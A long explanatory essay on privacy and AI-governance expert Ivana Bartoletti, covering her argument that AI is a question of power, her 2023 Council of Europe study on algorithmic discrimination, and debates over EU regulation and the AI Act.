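# Ivana Bartoletti on AI, power, privacy and rights

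## Her career and her argument that AI is a question of power

Ivana Bartoletti specialises in privacy and AI governance, which covers the rules, roles and design choices that direct how an organisation or state uses AI. She leads work in both fields at Wipro, a multinational technology services company, and advises the Council of Europe on AI and gender rights. She also co-founded the lobby group Women Leading in AI and wrote a short polemical book, *An Artificial Revolution: On Power, Politics and AI* (2020). Her central claim is that AI is primarily a political matter and only secondarily a technical one. She argues that people choose the data, purpose and rules of every system, that these choices favour some people over others, and that people with little power suffer most of the harm from mistakes. She thinks law and political decisions have to correct this, because better engineering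 will not.

Bartoletti takes a rights-based approach to AI, judging it by its effect on legally protected human rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. Throughout her work she refers to data protection, the body of law on how organisations may collect and use information about people. In the EU this is chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. She also refers to the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that bans some uses of AI and sets stricter duties for riskier uses, and to the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg-based human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU.

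### From human rights law to Wipro

Bartoletti came to technology from law and political science. She told AI Magazine's *The AI Interview* (2026) that she was drawn to it by an interest in who holds power, how they use it and whose interests it serves. Her biography at The Indigo Press, which published her book, lists posts as adviser to a Minister of Human Rights and as information governance manager at the counter-fraud service of the NHS, Britain's public health service. It also lists her as chair of the Fabian Society, a left-wing think tank affiliated to the Labour Party. By 2020 she was Technical Director for privacy at the consultancy Deloitte, according to Response-ability.tech's *AI power and politics with Ivana Bartoletti*.

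From January 2021 to January 2023 she was a Visiting Policy Fellow at Oxford, where she studied global information sharing in relation to privacy, security and human rights, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Ivana Bartoletti*. DataFest's *Ivana Bartoletti* (2025) also lists a Council of Europe study on AI and gender equality, which she co-wrote, and a later book, *A Digital Union Based on European Values*. In May 2026, AI Magazine gave her current title as Vice President and Global Chief Privacy & AI Governance Officer.

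Bartoletti works for a large technology company, which may seem odd for a critic of corporate power. She says that writing and advising governments matter, but that the real decisions about AI are made inside the organisations that build and deploy it. "I wanted to be in that room," she told AI Magazine. This fits her theory that the problem lies in who decides. Her employer also sells the kind of governance advice that stricter laws would make companies buy, which is a reason to look closely at her arguments for regulation but doesn't make them wrong.

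Bartoletti co-founded Women Leading in AI, as her publisher states. The Oxford profile and AI Magazine's 2026 interview call her the founder, but Finding Ada's *Dr Allison Gardner* records that Gardner, who researched machine learning at Keele University, co-founded the network in 2018.

### The argument of *An Artificial Revolution*

Bartoletti wanted the book to be something people could discuss at the kitchen table, she told Dawn Walter, the founder of a conference on anthropology and technology, in the interview *Ivana Bartoletti* (2020). The 144-page book starts by arguing that every database reflects somebody's decisions about what to record, about whom and in which categories, and that any prediction a computer draws from the records reflects those decisions too. This is what Bartoletti means when she calls the neutrality of data a myth. Suppose a bank builds a credit model that leaves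 out rent payments. A tenant who has paid on time for twenty years then looks much like a person with no history at all, and loses the loan even though nobody entered a false number.

Bartoletti says data behaves as capital because its returns go to those who already have plenty, which widens the gap. A company with a lot of data can build a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. She told Walter she was tired of hearing the common claim that data is the new oil. Unlike oil, which is gone once burned, data survives its use, and its owner can copy it, combine it with other data and use it for purposes nobody had in mind at the start.

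Diana takes the same idea further in *Rewriting Marx to expose the data society and AI*, replacing money with data in passages of Marx and finding that they describe today's information economy surprisingly well, with AI as the engine of growth. Bartoletti's book also treats the extraction of data as a new colonialism. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias make that case at length in *The Costs of Connection* (Stanford University Press). They argue that colonialism, which once annexed land, resources and working bodies, now annexes human life through the data companies can extract from it.

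The comparison with capital works well for accumulation but less well for the rest of her list, which includes nationalism and patriarchy. She says that these too derive from data's nature as capital, but a firm could hoard data in a society where men and women were equal, so she needs a further premise. Data also differs from a factory because two firms can use the same records at once. That suggests making companies share data, a less obvious remedy for machines or land.

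Bartoletti then describes collecting data as an act of both choice and violence. The most charitable reading is that the people whose data is collected rarely have a say. Privacy notices are supposed to secure consent, but people click through them because they need the service. She told Walter that no one person can carry the burden of protecting privacy, and that privacy is a collective good, a system of trust that everybody relies on. Four years later, in an interview with Samaan (2024) for *AI literacy is ‘crucial’ for individuals and more regulation is needed*, she called it "totally unfair" to hold individuals responsible for their own safety online.

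Even so, "violence" is a strong word, and it fits badly with the work of one of the writers she most admires. Caroline Criado Perez's *Invisible Women* (2019) is largely about data that nobody collected, because medical research and product tests left women out, and about the injuries that followed. The remedy is to collect more data about women. In Bartoletti's cases, the harm comes from collecting data on terms that the weaker party can neither refuse nor influence, and she could say so without weakening her argument.

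Two more of the book's themes appear in the publisher's blurb. One is the low-paid workers who train algorithms to recognise cancerous polyps. Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled by hand, so a product sold as automatic can depend on much labour that its buyers never see. The other is a "symbiotic relationship" between AI and right-wing populism. Bartoletti is more careful than the blurb, and in these remarks she does not claim that algorithms favour the right in particular. She writes that technology is behind much of the polarisation of public life, and that news has become a solitary experience as algorithms choose what each person reads. She also told Walter that mass unemployment through automation could feed discontent in countries already divided.

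There is some evidence that they can. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues (2022), compared users who had the personalised feed with a randomly chosen group who did not. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The study found no evidence that it boosted extreme parties more than moderate ones, so the results don't support a claim about populism.

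The year before the book, 7wData's *Women Leading In AI (WLinAI) Demand Tough Controls On Discriminatory Algorithms* (2019) reported Bartoletti's complaint that many consumers deal with machines by default through a subservient female assistant. The worry is that a household which gives orders all day to an obliging woman's voice will come to see women serving as normal. The University of Waterloo's *Is Alexa sexist?* describes research by Lai-Tze Fan, who examined hundreds of the voice-driven functions of Amazon's assistant and concluded that its design builds in expectations about women's work. Her finding doesn't establish whether owners of the device go on to treat women differently, which the argument depends on. Fan also points out that users can change the voice and that male-sounding ones have been less popular, so the companies are partly giving customers what they like. But companies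 still choose the default, and Google chose to randomise its assistant's default voice in nine countries.

Bartoletti concludes that "technology itself won't fix this. Only politics will." She dislikes the word "bias" for the same reason. In her book she calls it a soft term, and she told Walter that it gives the impression that a technical repair might be enough, when a fair outcome takes a conscious social choice. In a 2020 interview with ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, she used the term "techno-chauvinism" for the mistaken belief that an AI product can solve a problem that needs a political answer. The example in her book is the British government's encouragement of patients to put health questions to Amazon's Alexa to relieve family doctors, which does not address the underlying problem if the health service is short of money.

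Bartoletti says her book is not anti-technology, and she told ISACA she looked forward to systems that detect breast cancer early. But in the book she asks why no anti-AI movement has formed like the one against nuclear weapons, and she warns that AI without controls and international law will be just as dangerous.

The book seems to have had no full independent review, so it is hard to say how well it stands up to expert criticism. The praise on the publisher's page comes from endorsers, among them the Labour politicians David Lammy and Yvette Cooper and the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The Portobello Bookshop also reprints some short notices. One reviewer calls the book "a great read", and a London bookshop picked it as a book of the year.

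### The ten recommendations of 2019

Anyone who says that only politics will fix a problem owes an account of what politicians should do. Women Leading in AI had supplied one the year before, at a packed launch in the British Parliament. Best Practice AI's *Women Leading in AI puts forth 10 principles for responsible AI* prints the full list, which comes to this:

1. Regulate the deployment of AI on the model of medicines.
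2. Create an AI regulator, beside the existing data protection and data ethics bodies, that can audit algorithms, investigate complaints and impose fines.
3. Introduce a "Certificate of Fairness" for AI systems, with a visible quality mark.
4. Make algorithm impact assessments compulsory where AI significantly affects individuals.
5. Oblige public bodies to tell people when a machine has made a decision, how it did so, and what would have to change for a different result.
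6. Reduce the liability of companies that hold the certificate.
7. Make employers publish the effect of AI on their workforce and retrain staff whose jobs they automate.
8. Where an employer cannot redeploy those staff, make it pay into a digital skills fund.
9. Carry out an audit of the skills the country needs.
10. Build an education programme on the results, with data ethics in it and a scheme to bring young women and other under-represented groups into technology.

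The comparison with medicines is the most ambitious item. A drug company must show a regulator that its product is safe and works before selling it, and monitoring continues afterwards. Applied to AI, this would move the burden of proof from the injured person to the maker. This is difficult because a drug has a fixed composition and a stated use, while one language model can both rank job applicants and write advertisements. The EU AI Act comes closest to this approach. Makers of high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit, must assess them against the Act's requirements before sale and monitor them afterwards. But for most of these systems the maker does the assessment itself, which no drug regulator would accept. These duties do not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, postponed them.

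Impact assessments have done better. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) distinguishes them from audits. An audit examines the system itself, for instance by testing whether its outputs differ between groups, while an impact assessment examines how the system affects, or may affect, people. Canada has required federal departments to complete impact assessments for automated decision systems since 2019, though by government directive rather than statute. The AI Act will require public bodies and some private ones, such as lenders, to assess how high-risk systems may affect fundamental rights before using them. New York City instead bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a yearly independent bias audit.

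The fifth recommendation was partly law already. The GDPR requires public and private organisations to tell people about significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and to give meaningful information about the logic. The network also wanted a more practical explanation of what would have changed the result. If a council's system refuses a family priority for housing, the council should be able to tell them that they would have qualified with five years' residence instead of three. The family then knows what to dispute, and nobody has to publish any code. The GDPR does not spell out this duty, but in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice suggested that such an explanation could be sufficient. The case concerned an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check.

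The British government's 2023 white paper left AI to the existing regulators instead of proposing a single AI regulator. Sue Daley of the industry association techUK had argued at the launch for building on an existing institution to avoid duplicating work. The EU did give national authorities powers to investigate AI systems and fine their makers.

The Certificate of Fairness has no real counterpart in law. The CE mark that high-risk systems will carry in the EU certifies conformity with the AI Act, not fairness. *Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting* proposes a lighter measure, under which companies would report on the fairness of their AI much as they now report on their environmental record. The closest provision to reduced liability is a 2025 Texas law that offers a defence to companies that discover their own violations while following a recognised framework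 for managing AI risk.

The proposals on jobs have had the least success. New York State now asks employers on its mass-layoff notices whether automation played a part, which covers a small part of the seventh recommendation. The compulsory payment into a skills fund does not appear to have become law anywhere.

Villegas, in *Women Confront AI Discrimination*, called the list focused on the UK but reasonable as a conversation starter, which seems about right. Lawmakers elsewhere took up several of the same ideas, though there is no evidence that they took them from this report. In 2022, according to the Internet Governance Forum, Bartoletti launched the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights (AUDRi), a global coalition for human rights in the digital world, with Women Leading in AI and the women's rights organisation Equality Now.

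### Who sits where decisions are made

Six years after the book, Bartoletti makes the same argument more sharply. In *Artificial intelligence?*, an interview that appeared in April, she told Patete (2026) that whoever decides a system's data, goals and rules also decides who is "seen, evaluated, and rewarded". People can lose out in each of these three ways. A speaker of a minority language may not appear in the training data. A job applicant may appear in it but get a poor score because the system measures the wrong thing. Someone with a fair score may still gain nothing if the system's owner has set it to reward something else. Bartoletti adds that women, minorities and people living in poverty face more errors, surveillance and exclusion, and have fewer means of contesting them. This makes the problems last, because an error that nobody can challenge stays in the system.

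Patete also asked her about AfroféminasGPT, a chatbot that Afro-feminist activists built on anti-racist sources. It tends to define racism as a system of power, where a general chatbot might describe individual prejudice. To Bartoletti, this shows that a chatbot's answers depend on the texts and values its makers put in. By the same reasoning, the activists' chatbot is no more neutral than a commercial one. She can accept that, but she then needs a reason other than neutrality to prefer one to the other.

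Her view of women in technology follows from the same formula. Only 28 per cent of people working in AI in Europe are women, she told Samaan, and the usual response is to train more female programmers. Bartoletti wants that too, but she told Walter that it makes her angry when people present it as the way to better technology. A programmer at a firm that sells software for scoring welfare claimants can make the scores more accurate, but managers, boards and ministers usually decide whether to score claimants at all and whether claimants have a right of appeal. So Bartoletti wants women in politics, in the boardrooms of technology companies, and in auditing and investigative journalism, where people find out what has gone wrong.

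Research outside AI gives mixed evidence on whether women at the top decide differently. *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), by Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo, studied India, where some states reserve the headship of village councils for women by random rotation. It found that councils with a reserved headship invested more in what local women had asked for, such as drinking water. *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?* (2019), by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, studied Norway's rule that women fill at least 40 per cent of the seats on many company boards, and found little benefit for the other women in those companies. Bartoletti's case looks stronger for public office than for the boardroom, where directors of either sex answer to shareholders.

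### What the word "power" leaves open

A sceptic could object that "AI is about power" expresses a grievance without identifying which system is unjust or what anyone should change. Every AI system embodies somebody's choices, but this is as true of a good cancer-screening system as of a bad hiring tool. Knowing that one party has more power than another is not much help in identifying injustice either, since a hospital has more power than its patients and most of them want it to stay open.

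The ten recommendations address the part about change quite well because they assign specific duties: the public body must explain, the deployer must assess, and the regulator must investigate. Unlike a slogan, each duty is specific enough to disagree with.

The recommendations are weaker on which systems are unjust. The second would have the regulator enforce data protection, equality and human rights law. This is the best answer available to Bartoletti, because a system is unjust, at the least, when it violates rights that people already have. The certificate partly undoes this, because the network would let industry define the criteria for fairness, as with food labels. That would give the central decision to the companies whose power was the original concern. According to Best Practice AI, Roger Taylor of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation came close to saying so at the launch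 when he pointed out that the people most affected have no equal share in deciding what is fair.

The list also leaves out much of her own theory. If data is capital and its accumulation drives inequality, one would expect a proposal to address accumulation, such as limits on combining datasets or a duty to share them, but none of the ten does. Bartoletti told ISACA in 2020 that privacy, competition and consumer law should work together on the data market, which is at least a start. The gap is clearer on women's representation. None of the ten proposals would put a woman on a board or in a ministry. The last would encourage young women to go into technology, a remedy she called inadequate a year later.

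## How AI systems discriminate and what the law should require

Three years after the book, Bartoletti gave a much fuller account of which systems are unjust and what states should do about them. *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems* (Bartoletti and Xenidis, 2023), commissioned by the Council of Europe, examines algorithmic discrimination, the unequal treatment of protected groups that results from the design, data or use of an automated system. Bartoletti's co-author, Raphaële Xenidis, teaches European law at Sciences Po in Paris.

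### How bias gets into a system

Bartoletti and Xenidis use a scheme by the computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag to show that bias can enter at any stage, from the choice of problem to daily use. They reject the common view that biased data is to blame for everything, which suggests that a cleaner dataset would solve the problem. They say there are five types of bias but describe six.

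Historical bias exists in the world before anyone collects data. Women have earned less than men, so a lender's records can be accurate and still lead a model to offer women less credit. Representation bias comes from who is in the data. A company that advertises mainly in white neighbourhoods will have mainly white customers, and a model trained on their records may work badly for everyone else.

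Developers also have to decide what to measure. They can't directly measure how good a worker is, so they use something they can count, such as past promotions. Measurement bias arises when this substitute fits some groups less well than others. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a serious case in an American system that chose patients for extra care. The system used the cost of past treatment as a measure of illness. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the system rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

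Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups that differ. For example, an emoji or hashtag can have a local meaning in one community, so a moderation filter trained on posts from the general public may delete that community's harmless posts.

Evaluation bias can hide such faults from the tests that should catch them. In their 2018 Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of two standard sets of test photographs for face analysis. A system that failed on half of the darker faces in the second set, and made no other mistakes, would still score 93 per cent.

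Deployment bias arises when an organisation uses a model for a task it was not built for, or when the people who act on its output misread it. Bartoletti and Xenidis also describe automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement or a colleague's. An official who must check two hundred fraud scores a day may approve them all. Human review can also introduce bias. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people interpreted similar risk scores more leniently for white defendants than for Black defendants.

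### Amazon, Facebook and the Dutch tax authorities

The best-known cases in the study are now several years old. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built a tool to rank job applicants, using CVs from the previous ten years. Most of the CVs came from men, and the tool learned to mark women down. According to Bartoletti and Xenidis, neutralising words such as "women" did not solve the problem because the system could infer sex from other data. Amazon abandoned the tool and said its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates. The case is therefore good evidence of how such a system goes wrong, but not of how many women lost a job because of it.

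In 2020 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch placed a truck-driver advert on Facebook without choosing an audience. Facebook's delivery system showed it to 4,864 men and 386 women. An advert for an educator reached 6,456 women and 258 men. These are counts of who saw the adverts, and men may well be more likely to respond to one for truck drivers. But a woman who wanted the job and was not shown the advert might never have learned that the job existed, and she would have had no rejection to complain about.

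The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. A fraud-detection system treated dual nationality as a sign of high risk and flagged more than 20,000 parents. The tax authorities investigated a disproportionate number of families with an immigrant background, suspended their benefits and ordered some to repay what they had received. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. A parliamentary report found institutional bias and found that authorities had hidden information or misled parliament. A fairer score would have spread the accusations more evenly, but it would not have helped wrongly accused parents find out why they had been accused or appeal.

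### Why leaving out sex doesn't help

Removing sex from the data often fails to prevent discrimination because of proxies, which are pieces of data that stand in for a protected trait, as a postcode can for race.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women, all equally qualified, apply for a job. A model that is not given their sex selects everyone with an unbroken career, which 80 of the men and 20 of the women have. A man is four times as likely as a woman to be selected.

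Now suppose the model also requires a second trait with the same 80–20 split, and that the two traits are unrelated within each sex. Then 64 of the 80 men have both traits, but only 4 of the 20 women do. The ratio of men to women rises from 4:1 to 16:1, and deleting either trait only brings it back to 4:1. A real model may use hundreds of details that are each weakly correlated with sex, so removing any single one may not solve the problem.

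### Why existing law falls short

European law already prohibits a lot of this. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans discrimination, though only in connection with another right in the Convention. Protocol 12, which 20 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states had ratified by 2023, contains a general ban. EU directives prohibit discrimination at work and, for some groups, in goods and services. The law also recognises indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule such as a minimum height puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Using the hiring model above would normally count as indirect discrimination, but the employer could defend it by showing that it served a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

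Bartoletti and Xenidis think the main difficulty is enforcing these rules. A biased program can affect every applicant, not just the customers at one prejudiced bank clerk's desk. The clerk's customers might also compare how they were treated, but someone who applies online sees only their own refusal. Even organised campaigners struggle to get information. *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) describes how French groups requested details of a system that scores families on benefits and received the code of former versions and a partly blacked-out list of variables.

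Discrimination by an AI system is hard to prove. Courts shift the burden of proof to the defendant once a claimant has produced facts that suggest discrimination. But to produce those facts, the claimant may need statistics about other applicants, which only the defendant has. If the case gets further, the judge may have to decide whether the defendant struck the right balance between accuracy and fairness, and there are several incompatible definitions of fairness.

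Suppose 80 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, but only 50 of 100 in another, because discrimination has left the second group's members with less secure jobs. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those who would repay, which means 80 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other. To approve 80 per cent of both, it would have to lend to 30 people who will default, which would damage their credit records. Better data can't remove this disparity because the lender's predictions are already correct. The remedy has to come from policies that address the insecure jobs, as Bartoletti and Xenidis argue.

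The law may also fail to protect some people whom AI systems treat unfairly. A shop might charge users of a certain web browser more because they pay less attention to prices, and no equality law mentions browsers. Article 14 leaves some room for new groups because its list of protected traits ends with "other status". A system might also treat women and ethnic minorities acceptably on average but minority women badly, and the European Court of Human Rights has dealt with such combinations of grounds inconsistently.

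Existing law can work when a public body has the power to investigate. A Finnish tribunal found that a lender had discriminated against a man when it refused him credit online. The lender's model had counted his sex, language and rural home against him and had not used his credit history. Establishing this took an investigation by the equality ombudsman.

The EU AI Act doesn't replace these older laws. Kgomosotho (2025), in *Analysing the EU Ai Act’s Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, argues that the Act focuses on technical bias and so plays a supporting role to non-discrimination law.

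### What Bartoletti and Xenidis propose

Their main legal tool is the positive obligation, a state's duty to act to secure a right as well as to refrain from violating it. The Convention already imposes such duties on states in some circumstances. Bartoletti and Xenidis want governments to use them as the basis for requiring companies and public bodies to take reasonable steps against algorithmic discrimination before anyone complains. The steps required would depend on an organisation's size and means, as they do when employers adapt a workplace for a disabled employee.

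Makers and users of AI would also have to carry out equality impact assessments, in which they identify the risks to protected groups, estimate how likely and severe those risks are, decide who is responsible for them, reduce them, and continue to monitor them. The assessments would be public, and a bad result could keep a system off the market. Bartoletti and Xenidis also want states to consider requiring organisations to publish statistics on how their systems affect each protected group, including people who belong to several. Producing these statistics requires sensitive data, which data protection law restricts.

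The most original proposal concerns the burden of proof. If an organisation had taken no precautions, a court would presume that its system was biased, and the organisation would have to show that it had complied with the law. An organisation with an adequate assessment, audit or certificate could avoid the presumption. Bartoletti and Xenidis stress that the court would presume bias, which may turn out to be lawful, and not discrimination. The judge could then ask whether the precautions were adequate instead of choosing between fairness formulas.

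A Dutch case suggests how shifting the burden of proof works in practice. The study mentions a student who complained that her university's exam-monitoring software had trouble recognising dark-skinned faces. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that she had shown enough to require the university to prove it had not discriminated. The university produced data on its students' use of the software, and in 2023 the institute concluded that the software had not discriminated against her, though it criticised the handling of her complaint. Shifting the burden brought out evidence that she could not have obtained herself, but it did not guarantee that she would win.

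But the proposal depends heavily on the quality of the precautions. If companies can avoid the presumption with a cheap certificate, they will buy one. If the court has to examine whether the certificate was any good, it will again face some of the technical questions.

Equality bodies could also test systems by submitting matched CVs from fictitious applicants, and victims would be able to bring claims together. Thousands of rejected applicants might demonstrate a pattern that one person rarely can. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley, who says Workday's screening software discriminated against him, to pursue an age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40.

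The study also partly fills the gap the 2019 list left on women's representation. It recommends positive action, meaning measures that favour a disadvantaged group to bring about equality in practice. One option is to require that women get at least half of the highest-level posts in the technology sector. This would need careful drafting because, as Bartoletti and Xenidis note, EU law forbids quotas that give automatic preference.

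### The 2026 recommendation

On 4 March 2026 the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) confirms that the recommendation is based on the study. The recommendation does not bind states, and they need not apply it to AI activities that directly concern national security.

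| Proposal in the 2023 study | Position in the 2026 recommendation |
|---|---|
| A duty on makers and users of AI to take reasonable steps against discrimination | States should address the risks and encourage makers and users to promote equality "where appropriate" |
| Mandatory, public equality impact assessments | States should introduce human rights assessments that consider equality; public summaries are optional |
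| Published statistics on the effects on each protected group | Data on how systems work goes to authorities and, "where appropriate", to affected people |
| A presumption of bias where an organisation took no precautions | States should apply existing rules of evidence or consider new ones, including a shift in the burden of proof |
| Collective claims | States should consider them |
| Liability for negligence | States should review their rules and may consider strict liability |
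| Clear protection against discrimination by proxy and on overlapping grounds | The text covers both |
| At least half of top technology posts for women, as one option | States should encourage gender balance at all levels |

The recommendation keeps most of the study's ideas, but many became things for states to encourage or consider. It goes further than the study on strict liability, which would make a company pay for discrimination even if it had been careful. It also goes further on moratoriums and bans, as states should assess, where relevant, whether some uses of AI need them.

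In September 2025 the European Commission asked for softer wording on companies' duties. It did not want the draft to recommend additional positive obligations on makers and users of AI to promote equality, and it objected to calls for "effective measures" in several paragraphs. It also wanted the list of priority sectors limited to the AI Act's high-risk areas, or the draft to mention only monitoring for other sectors. The final text follows these requests closely. It omits "effective measures" in the relevant places and puts media, advertising, sport and culture in a separate sentence about monitoring. Other governments may have wanted the same changes, but the EU's 27 members hold a majority of the seats on the committee.

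The recommendation could still have some legal influence. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), which sets out EU governments' common position, states that the recommendation could affect the standards and codes of practice that put the AI Act into effect. Hungary disputed this in a statement circulated with the decision. According to the Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*, the organisation's anti-discrimination committee now plans to collect examples of good practice for governments.

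### Are people any fairer?

Critics of this approach can point out that human decisions are biased too. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back. Some of the companies may have used software to filter applications, but employers discriminated in this way long before AI.

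Automated decisions are also easier to examine than human ones. A tester can run the same CV through a model thousands of times, changing only the name, but a manager can't reread a CV without remembering the first reading. Changing a model can also reduce its bias. When Obermeyer's team changed the American healthcare algorithm to predict health as well as cost, the measured bias fell by 84 per cent.

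Xenidis has accepted much of this argument. The University of Edinburgh's *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, which presents an earlier report on EU equality law, suggests that algorithms might avoid discrimination better than people do if regulation is robust. The 2023 study likewise proposes using AI to detect discriminatory job adverts. But testing a system requires both access and a reason to do it, and a company that profits from the system may not want to test it. Debiasing also focuses on a model's inputs and outputs, so it can miss what happens when an organisation uses the model.

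A 2025 study of language models supports parts of both positions. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave higher scores to women than to comparable men, but lower scores to Black men. A check by sex alone would have missed the disadvantage to Black men, as the argument about overlapping grounds predicts.

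Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed once the tests included realistic details about the employer. The models then favoured Black and female applicants, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 per cent. The researchers cut the gaps to below 2.5 per cent by adjusting the models' internal workings. Employers who rent a model over the internet usually can't make this adjustment because they don't have access to those workings. The bias ran in the opposite direction to Amazon's, which is a good reason to test each system instead of assuming who will lose. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

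Keeping a person in charge is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people tend to follow a machine's advice even when it is biased, a tendency known as automation bias. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job candidates. Without AI advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the advice was strongly biased, they followed it up to 90 per cent of the time.

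Some evidence supports the worry about paperwork, and without enforcement, companies may not even produce the paperwork. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers under New York City's law on bias audits and found audit reports from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their software falls under it, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. The New York State Comptroller reported in 2025 that the city's review of 32 companies had found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

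Bartoletti and Xenidis's presumption of bias would partly make up for weak enforcement, because it would give companies a reason to carry out equality impact assessments even when an inspection is unlikely. However, nobody seems to have shown yet that these assessments reduce discrimination, and they cost money. Xenidis argues that if an automated system needs trained staff, representative data and regular audits to operate lawfully, its promised savings were too high from the start.

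## European regulation, data protection and digital sovereignty

American and Chinese companies dominate digital technology, and many executives and politicians blame the lack of European rivals on European rules and the cost of complying with them. Bartoletti (2024) disagrees in *A Digital Union Based on European Values*, a primer she wrote for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats. She says that Europe needs growth, but that gains in innovation and productivity at the expense of human dignity would not count as progress.

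### Why Europe has no Google

In an interview with Campolo (2024) for *A European digital model based on values*, Bartoletti called it "too simplistic" to say that regulation is why Europe has no Google or Amazon. She puts more weight on funding. European start-ups raised $95.7 billion in 2022, against $241.5 billion for American ones, and European companies often have to look abroad for the capital to expand. Microsoft bought Skype, which started in Europe, for $8.5 billion.

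Bartoletti also borrows the economist Mariana Mazzucato's argument that the American government paid for much of the research behind Silicon Valley's success. The Defense Department funded technology that smartphones rely on, and the National Science Foundation supported the work that led to Google's search algorithm. Bartoletti thinks the EU's research programmes are too short-term, and so opaque that nobody can trace what the money achieved. Mazzucato's argument is a good reply to people who credit Silicon Valley's success entirely to free markets. But it doesn't show that European rules are harmless, since a government could fund research generously and still burden the resulting companies with regulation.

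Mario Draghi, formerly Italy's prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, made the opposing case in a 2024 report for the European Commission. His argument is strongest on small companies trying to grow. Collison's *Draghi on Europe* repeats his count of around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. Rules that restrain large companies can also protect them from competition, because a start-up with 20 employees may have to deal with different regulators in every country where it sells, while Google can hire a department to do it.

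Draghi returned to the subject in a September 2025 speech, reprinted in Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025). He said the GDPR had made data about 20 per cent more expensive for European firms than for American ones. Mert Demirer and colleagues reached that estimate in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), using records from a large cloud-computing provider. They also found that European firms stored 26 per cent less data than comparable American firms after the GDPR. Some of that reduction was intended, because firms deleted data they had no good reason to keep. The effect on apps is harder to excuse. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR, and launches of new ones fell by half.

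The timing supports Bartoletti's argument that regulation does not explain Europe's lack of technology giants. Google and Amazon dominated their markets long before the GDPR took effect in 2018, although Europe already had a weaker data protection law. Japan and Canada regulate technology more lightly than the EU and have not produced a company like Google either. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), which is on Bartoletti's reading list, the law professor Anu Bradford blames Europe's fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and weaker record of attracting foreign talent. Draghi accepts much of this explanation.

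Draghi has the better evidence on small firms, and Bartoletti's book hardly engages with it. She asks whether regulation really holds Europe back and answers that "to some extent, it is" true. But she then concedes only that Europe has none of the dominant companies, and she never estimates what the rules cost. Some of that cost arises because national regulators interpret the same law differently, so companies spend more on lawyers without giving anyone more privacy. Someone who cares about rights could support Draghi on that point.

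### Digital sovereignty

The European Parliament's researchers define digital sovereignty as Europe's ability to act independently in the digital world. Bartoletti wants Europe to "stand tall" in global supply chains but warns against confusing this with protectionism. She cites France's Health Data Hub, which collects patients' data from across the country, as an example of dependence. Microsoft ran it because no French company met the government's requirements. She wants governments to create demand by putting public services online, and she wants new European funds for companies that have outgrown their first investors.

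She also counts regulation as a source of power. Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad, because companies that want access to the European market often find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. The GDPR became a model for other countries' privacy laws in this way. But a company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did at first with its social network Threads, and good regulation doesn't by itself give Europe its own products. The industrial side of the strategy has also been fragile. Bartoletti cited Intel's plan for a $19 billion chip factory in Germany as an early sign that EU support was working, but Intel cancelled it in 2025.

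### How the AI Act sorts uses by risk

The AI Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, as the European Commission's guide to the law explains. For example, the Act imposes few duties on face recognition used to unlock a phone, but it bars police from using face recognition to identify people in public places in real time, except in narrow cases such as a search for a missing person.

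| Level | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school | The Act bans the practice, with a few exceptions |
| High risk | Recruitment, credit, exam marking, AI in medical devices | Makers must manage risks, check their data, allow human oversight and assess the system before sale |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Companies must disclose that AI is involved |
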